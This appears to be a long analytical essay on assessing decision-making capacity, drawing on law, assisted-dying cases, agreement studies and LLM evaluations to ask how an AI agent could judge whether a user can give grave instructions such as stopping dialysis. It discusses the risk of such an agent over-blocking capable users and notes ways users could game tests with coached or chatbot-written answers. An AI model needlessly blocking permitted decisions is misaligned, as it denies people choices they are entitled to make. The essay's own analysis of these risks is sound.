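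Under the Act, the disturbance must cause the inability to decide. A man with schizophrenia who cannot follow a consultation because nobody has found him an interpreter therefore does not lack capacity. The disturbance may be temporary, which could plausibly cover the sleepless investor in the savings case, but it would have to leave him unable to decide, not just make him decide less well than usual.

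This list resembles the four abilities but does not include appreciation as a separate item. When a patient understands her prognosis but does not believe it, the question is whether she can use or weigh the information.

An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. Assessors must also take all practicable steps to help a person decide before finding that person incapable. These steps might include using plainer words or coming back at a better time of day.

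The duty to help people gain the capacity to decide becomes awkward when the decision is to die. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) pointed out that the assisted-dying bill for England and Wales imported this duty along with the rest of the Mental Capacity Act. Professionals would have had a legal duty to support people, including people with learning disabilities, in gaining the capacity to decide to end their lives. Some members of parliament might welcome that as inclusion, while others might fear that helping someone to be able to decide could become helping them to decide in favour. An AI agent that explains the options to a user and then judges the user's answers has a similar problem, because a leading explanation can prompt the answers that the agent accepts as evidence of capacity.

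### A refusal the court upheld

39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015) summarises a judgment of the Court of Protection, which handles disputes about capacity. In 2015 the trust that runs King's College Hospital in London asked the court to rule on a patient known as C, who had survived a suicide attempt and would almost certainly die without dialysis. The treatment would probably save her life, though there was a growing chance that she would always need it. She refused it, and her family supported her.

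The two psychiatrists who had examined C for the hospital were clear that she lacked capacity. An independent expert thought she had it, but his report had such serious shortcomings that the judge, Mr Justice MacDonald, gave it very little weight.

The hospital accepted that C could understand the information, retain it and communicate her decision. It argued only that she could not use or weigh the information, because she did not believe she would recover. The judge disagreed, finding that C acknowledged her good prognosis but weighed it against the discomfort of treatment, the fear of lifelong illness and disability, and the prospect of growing old with fewer possessions and without what she called her "sparkle". A person who can weigh a fact may still decide to give it no weight. The judge wrote that her decision would alarm and possibly horrify many people, but that this was not evidence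 that she lacked capacity. C died some days after the hearing.

He also called the case "finely balanced", open to several reasonable interpretations. In a case like that, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. The hospital had to prove that C lacked capacity and failed to. If C had been required to prove that she had capacity, she might have lost on the same evidence. Most assisted-dying statutes require the doctors to be satisfied that the patient has capacity, so an unresolved doubt blocks the request.

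The ruling left C's doctors free to go on offering dialysis and trying to persuade her. Similarly, an agent in the treatment case could cancel the treatment and tell the user that it can ask the clinic to rebook at any time.

### Whether graver decisions need more capacity

Appelbaum wanted the woman with gangrene to show greater capacity than patients usually must, because her life was at stake. Many judges and doctors share that view. *Biggest decision of them all* (Peisah, Sheahan and White, 2019) quotes the English appeal judge Lord Donaldson: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

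In the 1980s, the bioethicist James Drane set out a sliding scale for judging capacity. A patient who accepts a safe and effective treatment needs little more than awareness of the situation. Where the options are more evenly matched, the patient must understand them. A patient whose choice looks irrational and threatens life must show a reasoned appreciation of what it means. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the scale its best-known defence. They argued that any threshold for capacity balances letting people run their own lives against protecting them from harm, and that as the likely harm grows, protection should count for more and the threshold should rise.

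Suppose a mildly confused man has pneumonia, and antibiotics would almost certainly cure him. He meets the low standard for accepting them but not the high standard for refusing them, though his illness and his options are the same either way. Charles Culver, Bernard Gert and Mark Wicclair all objected to this asymmetry. If he is able to decide whether to have antibiotics, he should be able to accept or refuse them. Otherwise the doctor applies the high standard only to patients who disagree with her. A dangerous choice can also be easy to understand. Most people find "without this you will die" easier to grasp than the terms of a mortgage.

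Buchanan and Brock accepted the asymmetry. They replied that accepting and refusing have different consequences, so a person can be competent to do one and not the other. Their reply is not entirely convincing, because the man who accepts antibiotics is also supposed to know what would happen without them.

A better reply concerns how sure the doctor must be. *Assisted death in eating disorders* (2024), a review of published cases, states that riskier decisions require "more evidence (and/or degree) of capacity", but more evidence and a higher degree are different requirements. If only the evidence requirement applies, the man needs the same ability whether he says yes or no, but the doctor needs to be surer that he has it before she lets him die. Being 80% sure is enough for her to accept a yes, since giving antibiotics to a man who turns out to lack capacity does him no harm, but it may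 not be enough for her to accept a no. The asymmetry then comes from her uncertainty and from the harm that would follow if she wrongly judged him capable.

The evidence view also has drawbacks. Capable people who refuse treatment will face more questions than capable people who accept it, and some will be wrongly blocked from refusing. An assessor who dislikes the choice can also keep asking for more evidence indefinitely.

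Culver and Gert preferred to keep the standard for capacity fixed and ask separately whether a choice is so irrational that others may override it. That is more candid than calling a patient incapable because of what she chose. But it allows doctors to overrule some people who have capacity, which Mill's principle and English law rule out. Under Culver and Gert's approach, the court in C's case would have had to decide whether her reasons were good enough.

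The evidence view is the most practical one for an agent. The agent can cancel a gym membership without asking any questions and ask several before cancelling dialysis, while requiring the same level of capacity from both users.

### How far assessors agree

Experienced doctors can disagree widely about whether a person with mild Alzheimer's disease has the capacity to consent. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five doctors experienced in assessing dementia patients watched videotaped capacity interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people, without knowing who had which diagnosis. Their judgments agreed 98% of the time on the healthy people but only 56% of the time on the patients. The kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.14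 for the patients and statistically indistinguishable from chance.

In a second study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (2000), Marson and colleagues gave five doctors specific legal standards to apply before making their own overall judgment. Agreement on the patients rose to 76% and kappa to 0.48. The doctors agreed most (84%) on whether a patient had expressed a choice and least (67%) on whether the patient appreciated its consequences.

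Appelbaum takes the two results together as evidence that clear standards make assessors more consistent. That is probably right, but the second study, done after assessors were trained, used different patients. About half of them had moderate Alzheimer's disease, which may have made some of the judgments easier.

Assessors disagree about patients with anorexia as well as those with dementia. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* reports how 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the US judged one patient with anorexia from a written description. Of these, 31 found full capacity, 123 found diminished capacity and 69 found no capacity. The answers did not differ significantly between the three countries, so physicians disagreed within each country.

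Even when capacity is scored, someone has to choose the pass mark. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, a study of consent to research, applied two pass marks to the same group of patients. 84% of the patients failed on at least one ability when the pass mark was derived from healthy people's scores, and 62% did when it was based on experts' judgments. Whether eight of the patients were found to have capacity therefore depended on how the researchers set the pass mark.

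### Incapacity that doctors miss

Hospital doctors often fail to notice that a patient lacks capacity. Raymont and colleagues (2004) studied 302 consecutive patients admitted with acute medical illness. Of these, 72 were unconscious, severely impaired or unable to express a choice. The researchers assessed 159 others with the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and judged that 50 lacked capacity. The patients' medical teams had recognised this in only 12 of them.

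*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) compared several kinds of assessor on 195 patients of a medical ward in Lausanne. Excluding 38 patients who were plainly incapable, a senior psychiatrist judged that 14 lacked capacity. Experienced clinicians identified 8 of those 14 (57%) and wrongly passed the other 6. They correctly passed 96.5% of the capable patients and wrongly blocked 5. A standard questionnaire did worse on both counts, identifying only 5 of the 14 and wrongly flagging 12 capable patients. A short form may therefore be an unreliable way for an agent to check capacity.

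Neither study shows how often a dedicated assessor makes mistakes. Busy ward teams may never have considered whether a cooperative patient had capacity, whereas doctors handling an assisted-dying request have to. The counts also rely on the researchers' or the psychiatrist's view being correct. Appelbaum warns that there is no clear standard for checking a clinical judgment of capacity, and the agreement studies suggest that another psychiatrist might have picked a somewhat different group of 14.

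### Depression and the request to die

Almost all of this evidence concerns consent to treatment or research. Owen (2024), a professor of psychological medicine at King's College London, said in a talk titled *Capacity to end one's own life?* that capacity to end one's life is a novel test and that the profession is "at the foothills" of knowing how to define and reliably assess it.

Oregon's psychiatrists had similar doubts before their state's law took effect. *Attitudes of Oregon psychiatrists toward physician-assisted suicide* (1996) reports a survey of all 418 of them, of whom 321 responded. Psychiatrists would often evaluate a patient only once, but only 6% of respondents were very confident that they could adequately judge from a single evaluation whether a psychiatric disorder was impairing the patient's judgment. Another 43% were somewhat confident, and 51% were not confident at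 all. The survey measured confidence, not accuracy, and the psychiatrists had not yet assessed such requests under the law.

Depression worries assessors most because a wish to die can be one of its symptoms. In *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*, Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008) interviewed 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for assisted dying or had contacted an organisation that campaigns for it. Fifteen met the criteria for depression. By the end of the study, 18 of the 58 had received a prescription, and three of those 18 met the criteria for depression.

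The three depressed participants may have been failures of the safeguard, as critics believe, but the study can't settle this because it tested for depression and not for the impaired judgment that disqualifies a patient in Oregon. The other 12 depressed participants don't show that the safeguard worked either, because some may have died first or never made a formal request.

Of the 400 people in Oregon who died in 2025 from medication prescribed for assisted dying, doctors had referred two (0.5%) for a psychiatric assessment, according to the Oregon Health Authority. The share was 1.0% in 2024 and 2.7% from 1998 to 2023. These figures leave out people who were referred but then did not get or use a prescription, so the rate among everyone who asks could be higher. Even so, 0.5% is hard to reconcile with a study in which about a quarter of those interviewed were depressed, unless doctors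 are nearly always certain that the depression does not impair judgment. New York's compulsory evaluations may eventually show how many patients Oregon's approach misses.

Depression often leaves capacity intact. Appelbaum cites studies in which 20 to 25% of patients admitted to hospital with depression were impaired in at least one of the abilities, compared with about half of those admitted with acute schizophrenia. Milder depression, treated outside hospital, may not impair capacity at all. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (2020) includes one estimate, based on 37 studies, that a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had capacity to make treatment decisions. A rule that barred every depressed person from consenting would be wrong for most of them.

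In *Comorbid depression can compromise capacity*, Malhi and Hofstede (2026) accept that many depressed patients keep their capacity, but think current tests are inadequate for assisted dying. They write that depression compromises capacity in nearly a third of people who have it, and particularly affects appreciation. It can also make people rigid and pessimistic, so that they see only two options when there are five. Such a patient may still explain her illness and prognosis correctly.

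They want every person who asks for assisted dying to have a full psychiatric evaluation, ideally on several occasions and with information from family and previous doctors. They also favour adding a welfare criterion taken from the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. It requires both good evidence that the patient is making a serious mistake about her own interests and that she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely.

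The second part protects people without such a condition. The first part is more troublesome, because people disagree about whether a dying person who wants to die sooner is making a mistake. An assessor who thinks assisted dying is always wrong would always find the first part satisfied. This worry is realistic, because a 1997 survey of American forensic psychiatrists found that those who thought assisted dying was never acceptable also wanted stricter standards of capacity and were more likely to treat a mood disorder as automatic proof of incapacity. Among all who thought psychiatrists could properly take part, 58% would have treated major depression as automatic proof of incapacity.

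Wilson Jones (2026), in *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death*, draws on three decades of clinical work, much of it with cancer patients. She says senior clinicians often find incapacity where a junior doctor had found capacity. She also cites a study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients in which 47% of those with major depression had a high desire for a hastened death, compared with 12% of the others. All of her own patients who at first wanted to die stopped wanting to hasten death once they had proper support, though she does not claim this will always happen. Her patients had come to a psychiatrist, so they may differ from people whose wish for an assisted death is long settled, but her experience does show that a wish to die can change without any change in the illness.

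Reviewers can learn about these judgments only if assessors record how they made them. The Netherlands has allowed assisted dying for psychiatric suffering since the 1990s (van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2022, *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering*). In 2016 Doernberg, Peteet and Kim examined published Dutch reports on such patients and found that many gave only an overall verdict on capacity, with little about the separate abilities. The review committees publish only a selection of their cases (Bosma, Mink and colleagues, 2024, *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide*), and a doctor may have assessed a patient more carefully than the report shows. But nobody can check a verdict without the patient's answers. An agent's log should therefore include the user's words, not just "capacity confirmed".

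### A test written for requests to die

*A test for mental capacity to request assisted suicide*, by Stewart, Peisah and Draper, adapts the ordinary legal test of capacity to this decision. Their immediate concern was criminal cases in which someone had helped a person to die and the court needed to know whether that person had been capable of asking.

Peisah and colleagues later updated the test for doctors in Victoria. The patient should understand the illness and its likely course, the treatments available, and the alternatives to assisted dying, including palliative care. The patient should also be able to weigh this information, explain the choice and communicate it. The doctor asks how long the patient has wanted an assisted death and whether the wish fits views the patient expressed earlier. Patients may change their minds, but a change that coincides with a mental disorder calls for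 caution. The test ends with screening for undue influence, which is legally separate from capacity, though the doctor can look for it in the same conversation.

One item in the table goes further than the ordinary test: the doctor asks whether the patient has thought about the effect on family and friends. According to a note in the table, this item reflects the position of Peisah and Sheahan but not that of their co-author White. A patient who refuses dialysis does not have to show that she has considered her relatives' grief, and it is unclear why capacity should depend on it here. The question is still a good way to open a conversation about the decision.

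The test is guidance for doctors, and the article reports no trial of whether assessors who use it agree more often. It improves on a general assessment by replacing "does she understand?" with questions about this patient's illness, prospects and alternatives.

### Questions for the treatment case

An agent could adapt the same questions for the chronically ill user who wants to cancel the appointments and prescriptions that keep them alive. The questions are simple, but how well software can judge the answers is a separate problem. In the table, the user is on dialysis.

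| What the agent needs to know | What it could ask | An answer that raises doubt | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user understand the treatment? | "What does the dialysis do for you?" | "Nothing. It's a check-up." | "It does the work of my kidneys." |
| Does the user appreciate what stopping means for them? | "What do you expect to happen to you if it stops?" | "Other people get ill. I'll be fine." | "I'll die, probably quite soon." |
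| Can the user compare the options? | "What makes stopping better for you than carrying on, or than changing the treatment?" | "I can't think. Just do it." | "It takes three days a week and I'm exhausted on the others." |
| Is there a settled choice? | "Do you want me to cancel everything, or only this week?" | "Everything. And book my taxi for Thursday's session." | "Everything, as I said on Monday." |
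| Is this a new wish? | "How long have you been thinking about this?" | "Since last night." | "Since the spring. My doctor knows." |
| Could something temporary be affecting the user? | "Have you had a fever, a new medicine or a bad few nights?" | "I've been muddled since I missed two sessions." | "No, I feel the same as usual." |

The doubtful answers are reasons to ask again in different words or later in the day, or to suggest that the user talk to the clinic first. They don't prove incapacity. "Just do it" may come from a tired person who dislikes explaining themselves to software, and "since last night" may follow bad news from a scan. If an answer suggests that the user is in a suicidal crisis, the agent should stop asking questions and help them reach a person straight away.

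When the kidneys fail, waste products build up in the blood, which Appelbaum lists among the treatable causes of impaired thinking. A user who has already missed dialysis sessions may therefore be less able to decide whether to skip more. In that case, the practicable step most likely to restore their capacity is the treatment they are asking to cancel. They can still refuse it, but the agent should suggest that they speak to the clinic that day.

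The agent does not have to ask all six questions every time. Asking what the user expects to happen is a good start because it tests both understanding and appreciation. A user who replies "I'll die, I've talked it over with my kidney doctor since the spring, and I'm too tired to go on" has already answered most of the other questions.

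## Whether software can assess capacity

An agent can easily ask a dialysis patient what they expect to happen if the treatment stops, but judging whether the answer shows capacity is much harder. Philip Nitschke, an Australian former doctor who founded the right-to-die organisation Exit International, has made the most explicit proposal to leave that judgement to software. He designed the Sarco, a capsule for assisted suicide, and wants an AI test to replace the psychiatrist's assessment of people who ask to use it.

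### The Sarco test

Farrant's *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (2026) describes the current plan. The user would talk to an on-screen avatar, and the software would decide from the conversation whether the user had capacity. A pass would authorise the user to go ahead within the next 24 hours, after which they would have to retake the test.

Nitschke has described other versions. The one in WIRED's *The Doctor Behind the ‘Suicide Pod’ Wants AI to Assist* (2024) has only three fixed questions: who the user is, where they are, and whether they know that going ahead will kill them. A man who wrongly believes he has a fatal illness could answer all three correctly. The plan in proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022) was much fuller, drawing on the test that Stewart and colleagues wrote for requests to die and adding the Mini-Mental State Examination. The test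 would take one to two hours, and the user would have to get the same result on another day. A user without a serious physical illness would also have to be over 50, which Nitschke treats as a sign of enough life experience.

Most time limits in assisted-dying laws are minimums, but the 24-hour limit is a maximum. It stops someone from relying on a pass from last month, but it also gives a hesitant user a reason to hurry. Capacity can still change within a day, since a person who passes at noon may be drunk by the evening.

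Nitschke argues on principle that an adult of sound mind should not need a doctor's permission to die. He also argues that psychiatrists bring their own views to the assessment, so the same patient gets different answers from different psychiatrists. The studies of how far assessors agree give this claim some support. Psychiatrists willing to do the assessment can also be scarce. According to Prospect's *My appointment with Dr Death* (2025), Nitschke had to search all over Europe for one to approve the first person to use the capsule.

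Software would not remove the gatekeeper, though, because somebody has to set the pass mark. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out that even the MacCAT-T manual gives no score at which a patient counts as competent. An organisation that campaigns for easier access to assisted dying would set the pass mark for the Sarco. An organisation opposed to assisted dying could just as easily set it so high that nobody passed.

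Nitschke's plan for checking the software is also hard to reconcile with his criticism of psychiatrists. He told proto.life that he would first compare its results with those of an experienced psychiatrist. If psychiatrists are as unreliable as he believes, agreement with one is poor evidence that the software is right, and disagreement does not show which is wrong.

Nitschke says he has not found a single psychiatrist who likes the idea. Critics told Euronews that such a system could mistake distress for informed consent. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automation, said in 2021 that nobody would be able to see how the software reached its decisions and that it could entrench existing biases. Psychiatrists can be opaque too, but a court or a colleague can question them. Theo Boer, an ethicist who spent nine years reviewing assisted deaths for the Dutch government,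 told WIRED that leaving the matter to the market would be dangerous, though he agrees that doctors carry too much of the burden. Gizmodo's *Controversial Swiss Suicide Pod Gets an AI-Powered Mental Fitness Upgrade* objects on grounds of dignity, arguing that a person at the end of life deserves the attention of another human being. Some dying people would no doubt agree, but others may prefer software to a disapproving stranger.

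By January 2026 only one person had used the Sarco, a 64-year-old American woman who died in Switzerland in September 2024. According to Futurism, the AI test was not working at the time, and a Dutch psychiatrist assessed her. Nitschke says early versions of the software now run, but nobody has independently validated them. He intends to build the software into a new capsule for couples and hopes to use it alongside psychiatric reviews for now. Swiss authorities consider the Sarco incompatible with Swiss law. TicinoNews' *Capsula Sarco, per il TF è possibile consultare i documenti legali* (2026) reported that prosecutors were still gathering evidence about the 2024 death in June 2026. That month, the Federal Court let them see documents from two members of a law firm who had advised the organisation involved.

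### Language models on written cases

No published study seems to have had a language model conduct or score a capacity interview with a real person. The closest is *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026), which used the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to one hospital for a legal capacity assessment. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, a different or milder measure, or no measure. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet an anonymous summary of each file, without the board's conclusion, and the text of the law.

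Gemini matched the board most often, in 86.3% of cases. But the board had recommended full guardianship for 65.8% of the people, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65.8%. When the researchers reran all the cases about a month later, each model repeated its earlier answer 94% to 97% of the time.

The models did worst on 27 people for whom the board had recommended a form of guardianship meant for old age, disability or serious illness. By law, this form depends on the person's own request. The models agreed with the board in only about 30% of these cases and mostly recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries did not record whether the person had made a request, but the researchers think this missing information explains only part of the error. They suspect that the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the person's remaining abilities.

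The 86.3% result is limited evidence that an agent could assess capacity, because specialists had already examined these people and recorded findings such as poor insight or disorientation. The models only had to match those findings to a legal category. An agent would have to obtain the findings itself from a user's messages. Guardianship also depends on whether people can manage their affairs in general, whereas an agent needs to know whether a user can make a particular decision at the time. Developers have since released stronger models, but they would still depend on what the summary contained.

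A developer also cannot simply automate an existing interview. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of instruments that might suit requests for assisted suicide, finds that both the MacCAT-T and the Swiss U-Doc assume the person is ill and choosing between treatments. Assessors can adapt the wording, but a test for someone moving their savings would need new questions and evidence that those questions work.

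Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, tested whether people and models make clinical judgements that are consistent with each other. They gave 35 physicians and psychologists and seven models fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. For each description, the participants rated how well the person functioned, then decided whether that person needed constant or long-term help from someone else, as Polish disability boards have to do. People with the lowest ratings should be the most likely to need help, but the researchers found no significant link between the rating and the decision among either the clinicians or the models. With only seven models, the study could have missed a real link, though the link should be strong if the decision is based on the rating.

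Changing the order of the information or attaching an irrelevant photograph had no significant effect on either the models or the clinicians, so the models were not obviously easier to mislead. The models also scored much higher than the clinicians on a measure of intellectual humility (41 against 29 on average), but their scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An agent adding "I may be wrong" to its verdict is therefore not evidence that it judged carefully. A better precaution is to use a written rule to derive the verdict from the user's recorded answers, so that a reviewer can see when the verdict doesn't match the answers.

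### Recognising mania, psychosis and suicide risk

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes SIM-VAIL, an audit in which simulated users talk to chatbots. Its 30 scenarios combine five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania and insecure attachment) with six aims that the simulated user never states, such as getting a distorted belief confirmed or playing down symptoms. The chatbots are scored from 1 to 10 on, for example, how far they encouraged a risky action or treated the illness as a gift.

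In one scenario, a manic user is excited about high-risk decisions, which may include a large financial bet, and presents them as urgent and obviously right. This is close to the savings case. In another, a depressed user who has been skipping therapy wants to be told that this is wise, which resembles a possible version of the treatment case.

SIM-VAIL measures how a chatbot responds, and a good response does not prove that the chatbot has recognised the illness. A chatbot that urges caution about every large bet might score well with the manic user without noticing the mania. It would be useless as a capacity check because it would treat a calm investor with a considered plan the same way. SIM-VAIL includes control users, and an audit of agents would need them too. All the simulated users would give the same grave instruction, some with capacity and some without, and the auditors would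 count how many in each group the agent stopped.

Suicide risk is difficult to judge even for clinicians, and it can rise or fall within a single conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that clinicians combine what a person says with their circumstances and history. Some verbal signs are indirect, such as describing oneself as a burden. The strongest predictors are earlier suicide attempts and self-injury, a history that most AI systems cannot access. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite research in which chatbots underestimated the risk. They quote a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide in the next couple of years.

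Suicide risk and lack of capacity can each occur without the other. In the assisted-dying case, software that flags every wish to die will flag every user, because every request expresses that wish. The agent should treat such a flag as a sign of a possible crisis, not as a finding of incapacity.

### What a clinician sees and what an agent sees

A clinician in the room with a patient notices much that never appears in text, but an agent with long access to a user's affairs has other evidence, some of which a clinician would find useful.

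| Evidence | Clinician in the room | Chatbot with one text conversation | Agent with months of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and manner | Slurred words, long pauses, tremor, tears | Spelling and tone | Spelling and tone, compared with the user's usual style |
| Physical causes | Can take a temperature or order a blood test | Only what the user reports | Perhaps a new prescription or a missed appointment |
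| Hour | Usually office hours | The time of the message | Whether this user is normally awake then |
| History of the wish | Medical notes, relatives, the patient's account | The user's account | Earlier messages on the subject |
| Change in behaviour | Earlier visits, relatives | Very little | Spending, sleep, cancelled plans, contact with friends |

A clinician has less of an advantage when the meeting is short. Wodziński and colleagues note that Polish disability boards sometimes decide in under ten minutes, in a setting quite unlike the person's everyday life.

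Suppose the sleepless investor normally writes to the agent between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. Over the past week he has written at all hours, bought three expensive guitars and cancelled dinner with his sister. All of this could have innocent explanations and doesn't prove that he lacks capacity, but it gives the agent good reason to ask questions before moving his savings. The agent has to compare his behavior with his own past, because a message at 3 a.m. would be normal from a nurse who works night shifts.

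Records can also count in a user's favour. In the treatment case, the user sent their kidney doctor a message in March saying they wanted to stop treatment by winter. That message is better evidence of a settled wish than anything they type tonight. If the agent searches only for warning signs, it will overlook such messages and wrongly block more people.

Some users find assessment by text harder than others do. Karneboge and colleagues note that the MacCAT-T depends heavily on verbal ability, especially on recalling what the assessor said, which can put people with dementia at a disadvantage. The version for research consent reduces the problem by giving people the information on cards. An agent could similarly keep the facts on the screen while the user answers. That would help people with poor recall, but not people who find it hard to write.

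### Age

A fluent 16-year-old might do well in a conversation that tests capacity, so the agent has to check age separately. Most of the assisted-dying laws described above cover only adults, and a minor usually cannot make a binding investment.

Some companies estimate from a user's activity whether they are a minor. These estimates are least useful around the age of 18, where they matter most, because 17- and 18-year-olds write about the same things in much the same way. Even if an estimate were never wrong by more than three years, an agent that had to stop every minor would need to ask for proof of age from everyone who seemed younger than 21, including many adults. For an instruction that could do serious harm, a record of age that someone has already verified is far better, and the user's bank or pension provider will often have one. The agent can use the estimate to decide when to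 ask for that record.

### Rehearsed and borrowed answers

A fixed set of questions tests capacity only if users work out the answers themselves. A friend could teach someone the answers to the three Sarco questions in a minute. A longer test takes more preparation, but Stewart and colleagues have published theirs, and anyone who has taken a test can describe it to others.

Chatbots make the problem worse, because a user can paste each question into another chatbot and ask for a reply that shows good understanding and sound reasons. The agent would then be assessing that chatbot instead of the user. Follow-up questions defeat a memorised script, but not a helper who sees each question as it arrives. Questions about the user's own life work better, unless the user has told the helper about it. A live voice or video conversation leaves less time for outside help, and a meeting in person leaves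 almost none.

Prepared answers don't show that a user lacks capacity. Many people rehearse before they see a consultant, and a user writing in a second language may want help with the wording. If the agent suspects outside help, it could ask the user to explain the decision again in a call, even roughly, before drawing any conclusion.

A user who lacks capacity may also pass a test by retaking it. Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of the people who lack capacity, and each attempt is independent. The chance that such a person passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each failure may have an even higher chance. The models in the Turkish study gave consistent answers when the summary stayed the same, but that does not protect against a user who changes their own answers. An agent therefore needs to remember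 failed attempts and find out what has changed since the last one.

### What a pass is worth

The chance that a user who passes a capacity test actually lacks capacity depends on how many of the users tested lack it. Suppose a test passes 90% of users who have capacity and fails 90% of those who lack it. If 100 users in 1,000 lack capacity, the test wrongly passes 10 of them and correctly passes 810 of the other 900, so about 1 in 80 of those who pass lacks capacity. If 500 users lack capacity, the test wrongly passes 50 and correctly passes 450, so 1 in 10 of those who pass lacks capacity.

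If *b* is the share of users who lack capacity, and the software misjudges users with and without capacity at the same rate *e*, then the share of the users it passes who lack capacity is *be* / (*be* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *e*)). The table gives results per 1,000 users for a 10% error rate.

| Users who lack capacity | Wrong passes | Share of passed users who lack capacity | Wrong blocks | Share of blocked users who have capacity |
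|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 1 | About 1 in 900 | 99 | About 11 in 12 |
| 100 (10%) | 10 | About 1 in 80 | 90 | 1 in 2 |
| 500 (50%) | 50 | 1 in 10 | 50 | 1 in 10 |

An agent that tests everyone who gives a grave instruction may be nearer the top row of the table, where nearly all the people it blocks are entitled to go ahead. If it tests only users who already show warning signs, it moves down the table, where a block is more likely to be correct and a pass is less likely to be. It also never tests users who lack capacity but show no warning signs.

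Compared with the experienced clinicians in the Lausanne study, a test that correctly classified 90% of people with capacity and 90% of people without it would wrongly pass far fewer people but block nearly three times as many capable ones. Nobody has shown that a model can reach that accuracy from a conversation. An average can also hide poor results on borderline users, as it did in Turkey, and these are the users an agent most needs help assessing.

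### Privacy

The records that would improve an agent's judgement are often the most private ones. Reading months of messages for signs of mania amounts to psychiatric screening, which a user who installed the agent to pay bills never asked for. Saltz and Leibowicz add that AI systems lack a way to ask for medical history safely and in compliance with strict American privacy law.

The agent could ask for permission in advance, on an ordinary day, and say which records it would check and for which kinds of instruction. A user might agree to a check of sleep and spending before any transfer above half their savings, and refuse all other checks. Some of the processing can stay on the user's device. Nitschke plans to keep his first test program offline, though his reason is to prevent hacking.

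Storage is harder, because the agent's log has to include the user's own words. People the user never had in mind can end up reading them, such as an insurer after a data breach or a relative in a dispute over a will. Prosecutors may also get access, as they did to a law firm's documents under the Swiss ruling on the Sarco. One compromise is to keep the answers to the consent questions and delete any guesses about mood that the agent drew from other messages. Users who expect an admission of low mood to be used against them years later will stop confiding in the agent, which will then have less information when they are in real danger.

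### Users with a psychiatric diagnosis

Most psychiatric patients have the capacity to make treatment decisions, but a sizeable minority do not. Software built to minimise its total errors would therefore learn to require more evidence of capacity from anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis. That might be accurate on average, but the capable majority would repeatedly have to prove their capacity because some other patients lack it.

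A diagnosis can still be a fair reason to ask a question. If a user with bipolar disorder has hardly slept and wants to invest everything, the agent can ask about sleep and whether this feels like an earlier episode. It should also ask about sleep if a sleepless user has no diagnosis. The agent should then base its decision on the answers. If the user explains the risks correctly, gives reasons and has held the plan for months, the diagnosis does not justify blocking the investment.

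Developers can test for this kind of discrimination. Wodziński and colleagues gave each model two versions of every case, with the same relevant facts, and compared the decisions. An agent's developer could do the same with records that differ only in whether they mention schizophrenia, and count how often the agent answers the same instruction differently.

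## Detecting pressure from other people, from circumstances and from the agent

A user can pass a capacity test and still give an instruction only because her husband told her to, so the agent should check voluntariness separately. That check needs a definition of voluntariness, because almost everyone listens to someone else before making a serious decision.

### Which influences make consent invalid

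*Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, 2009) offers a definition drawn from American law, under which an influence makes a choice involuntary only if it is external, intentional, illegitimate and a cause of the choice. The paper is about consent to medical research, but the four conditions work for most other decisions.

An external influence comes from outside the person. The US Supreme Court upheld the confession of a man who said hallucinated voices had ordered him to confess, because he had no evidence that the police had coerced him. His illness might have affected his capacity, but nobody had pressured him.

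An influence is intentional if somebody exerts it to affect the choice. Poverty can leave a person with only one tolerable option without anyone intending it. Appelbaum and colleagues hold that such circumstances do not make a choice involuntary, except perhaps in extraordinary cases, since otherwise no poor person could consent to research.

Whether a threat is legitimate depends on who makes it. A wife is entitled to tell her husband that she will leave him unless he joins a study that treats his drinking, but his doctor is not entitled to threaten to stop treating him unless he joins, because the doctor has a duty to look after him. If he had already decided to join, the doctor's threat is still wrong, but his consent is valid because the threat did not cause his choice.

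The table applies these conditions to the kinds of influence an agent is most likely to meet.

| Influence | Example | Does it make consent invalid? |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion: a threat or force | "Stop the dialysis or I'll put you in a home." | Yes, if it changed the choice |
| Undue influence: pressure that overbears a person's judgement without an open threat | A son who does all his mother's shopping complains every day about what her care costs | Yes, if it changed the choice |
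| Manipulation: deceiving someone or playing on a weakness | A fraudster posing as a fiancé recommends an investment | Yes, if it changed the choice; deception also leaves the user misinformed |
| An offer | A broker waives the fee for transfers made this week | Usually not, unless the offer makes the user ignore the risks |
| Hard circumstances | A patient cannot afford the taxi to the clinic | Not usually |

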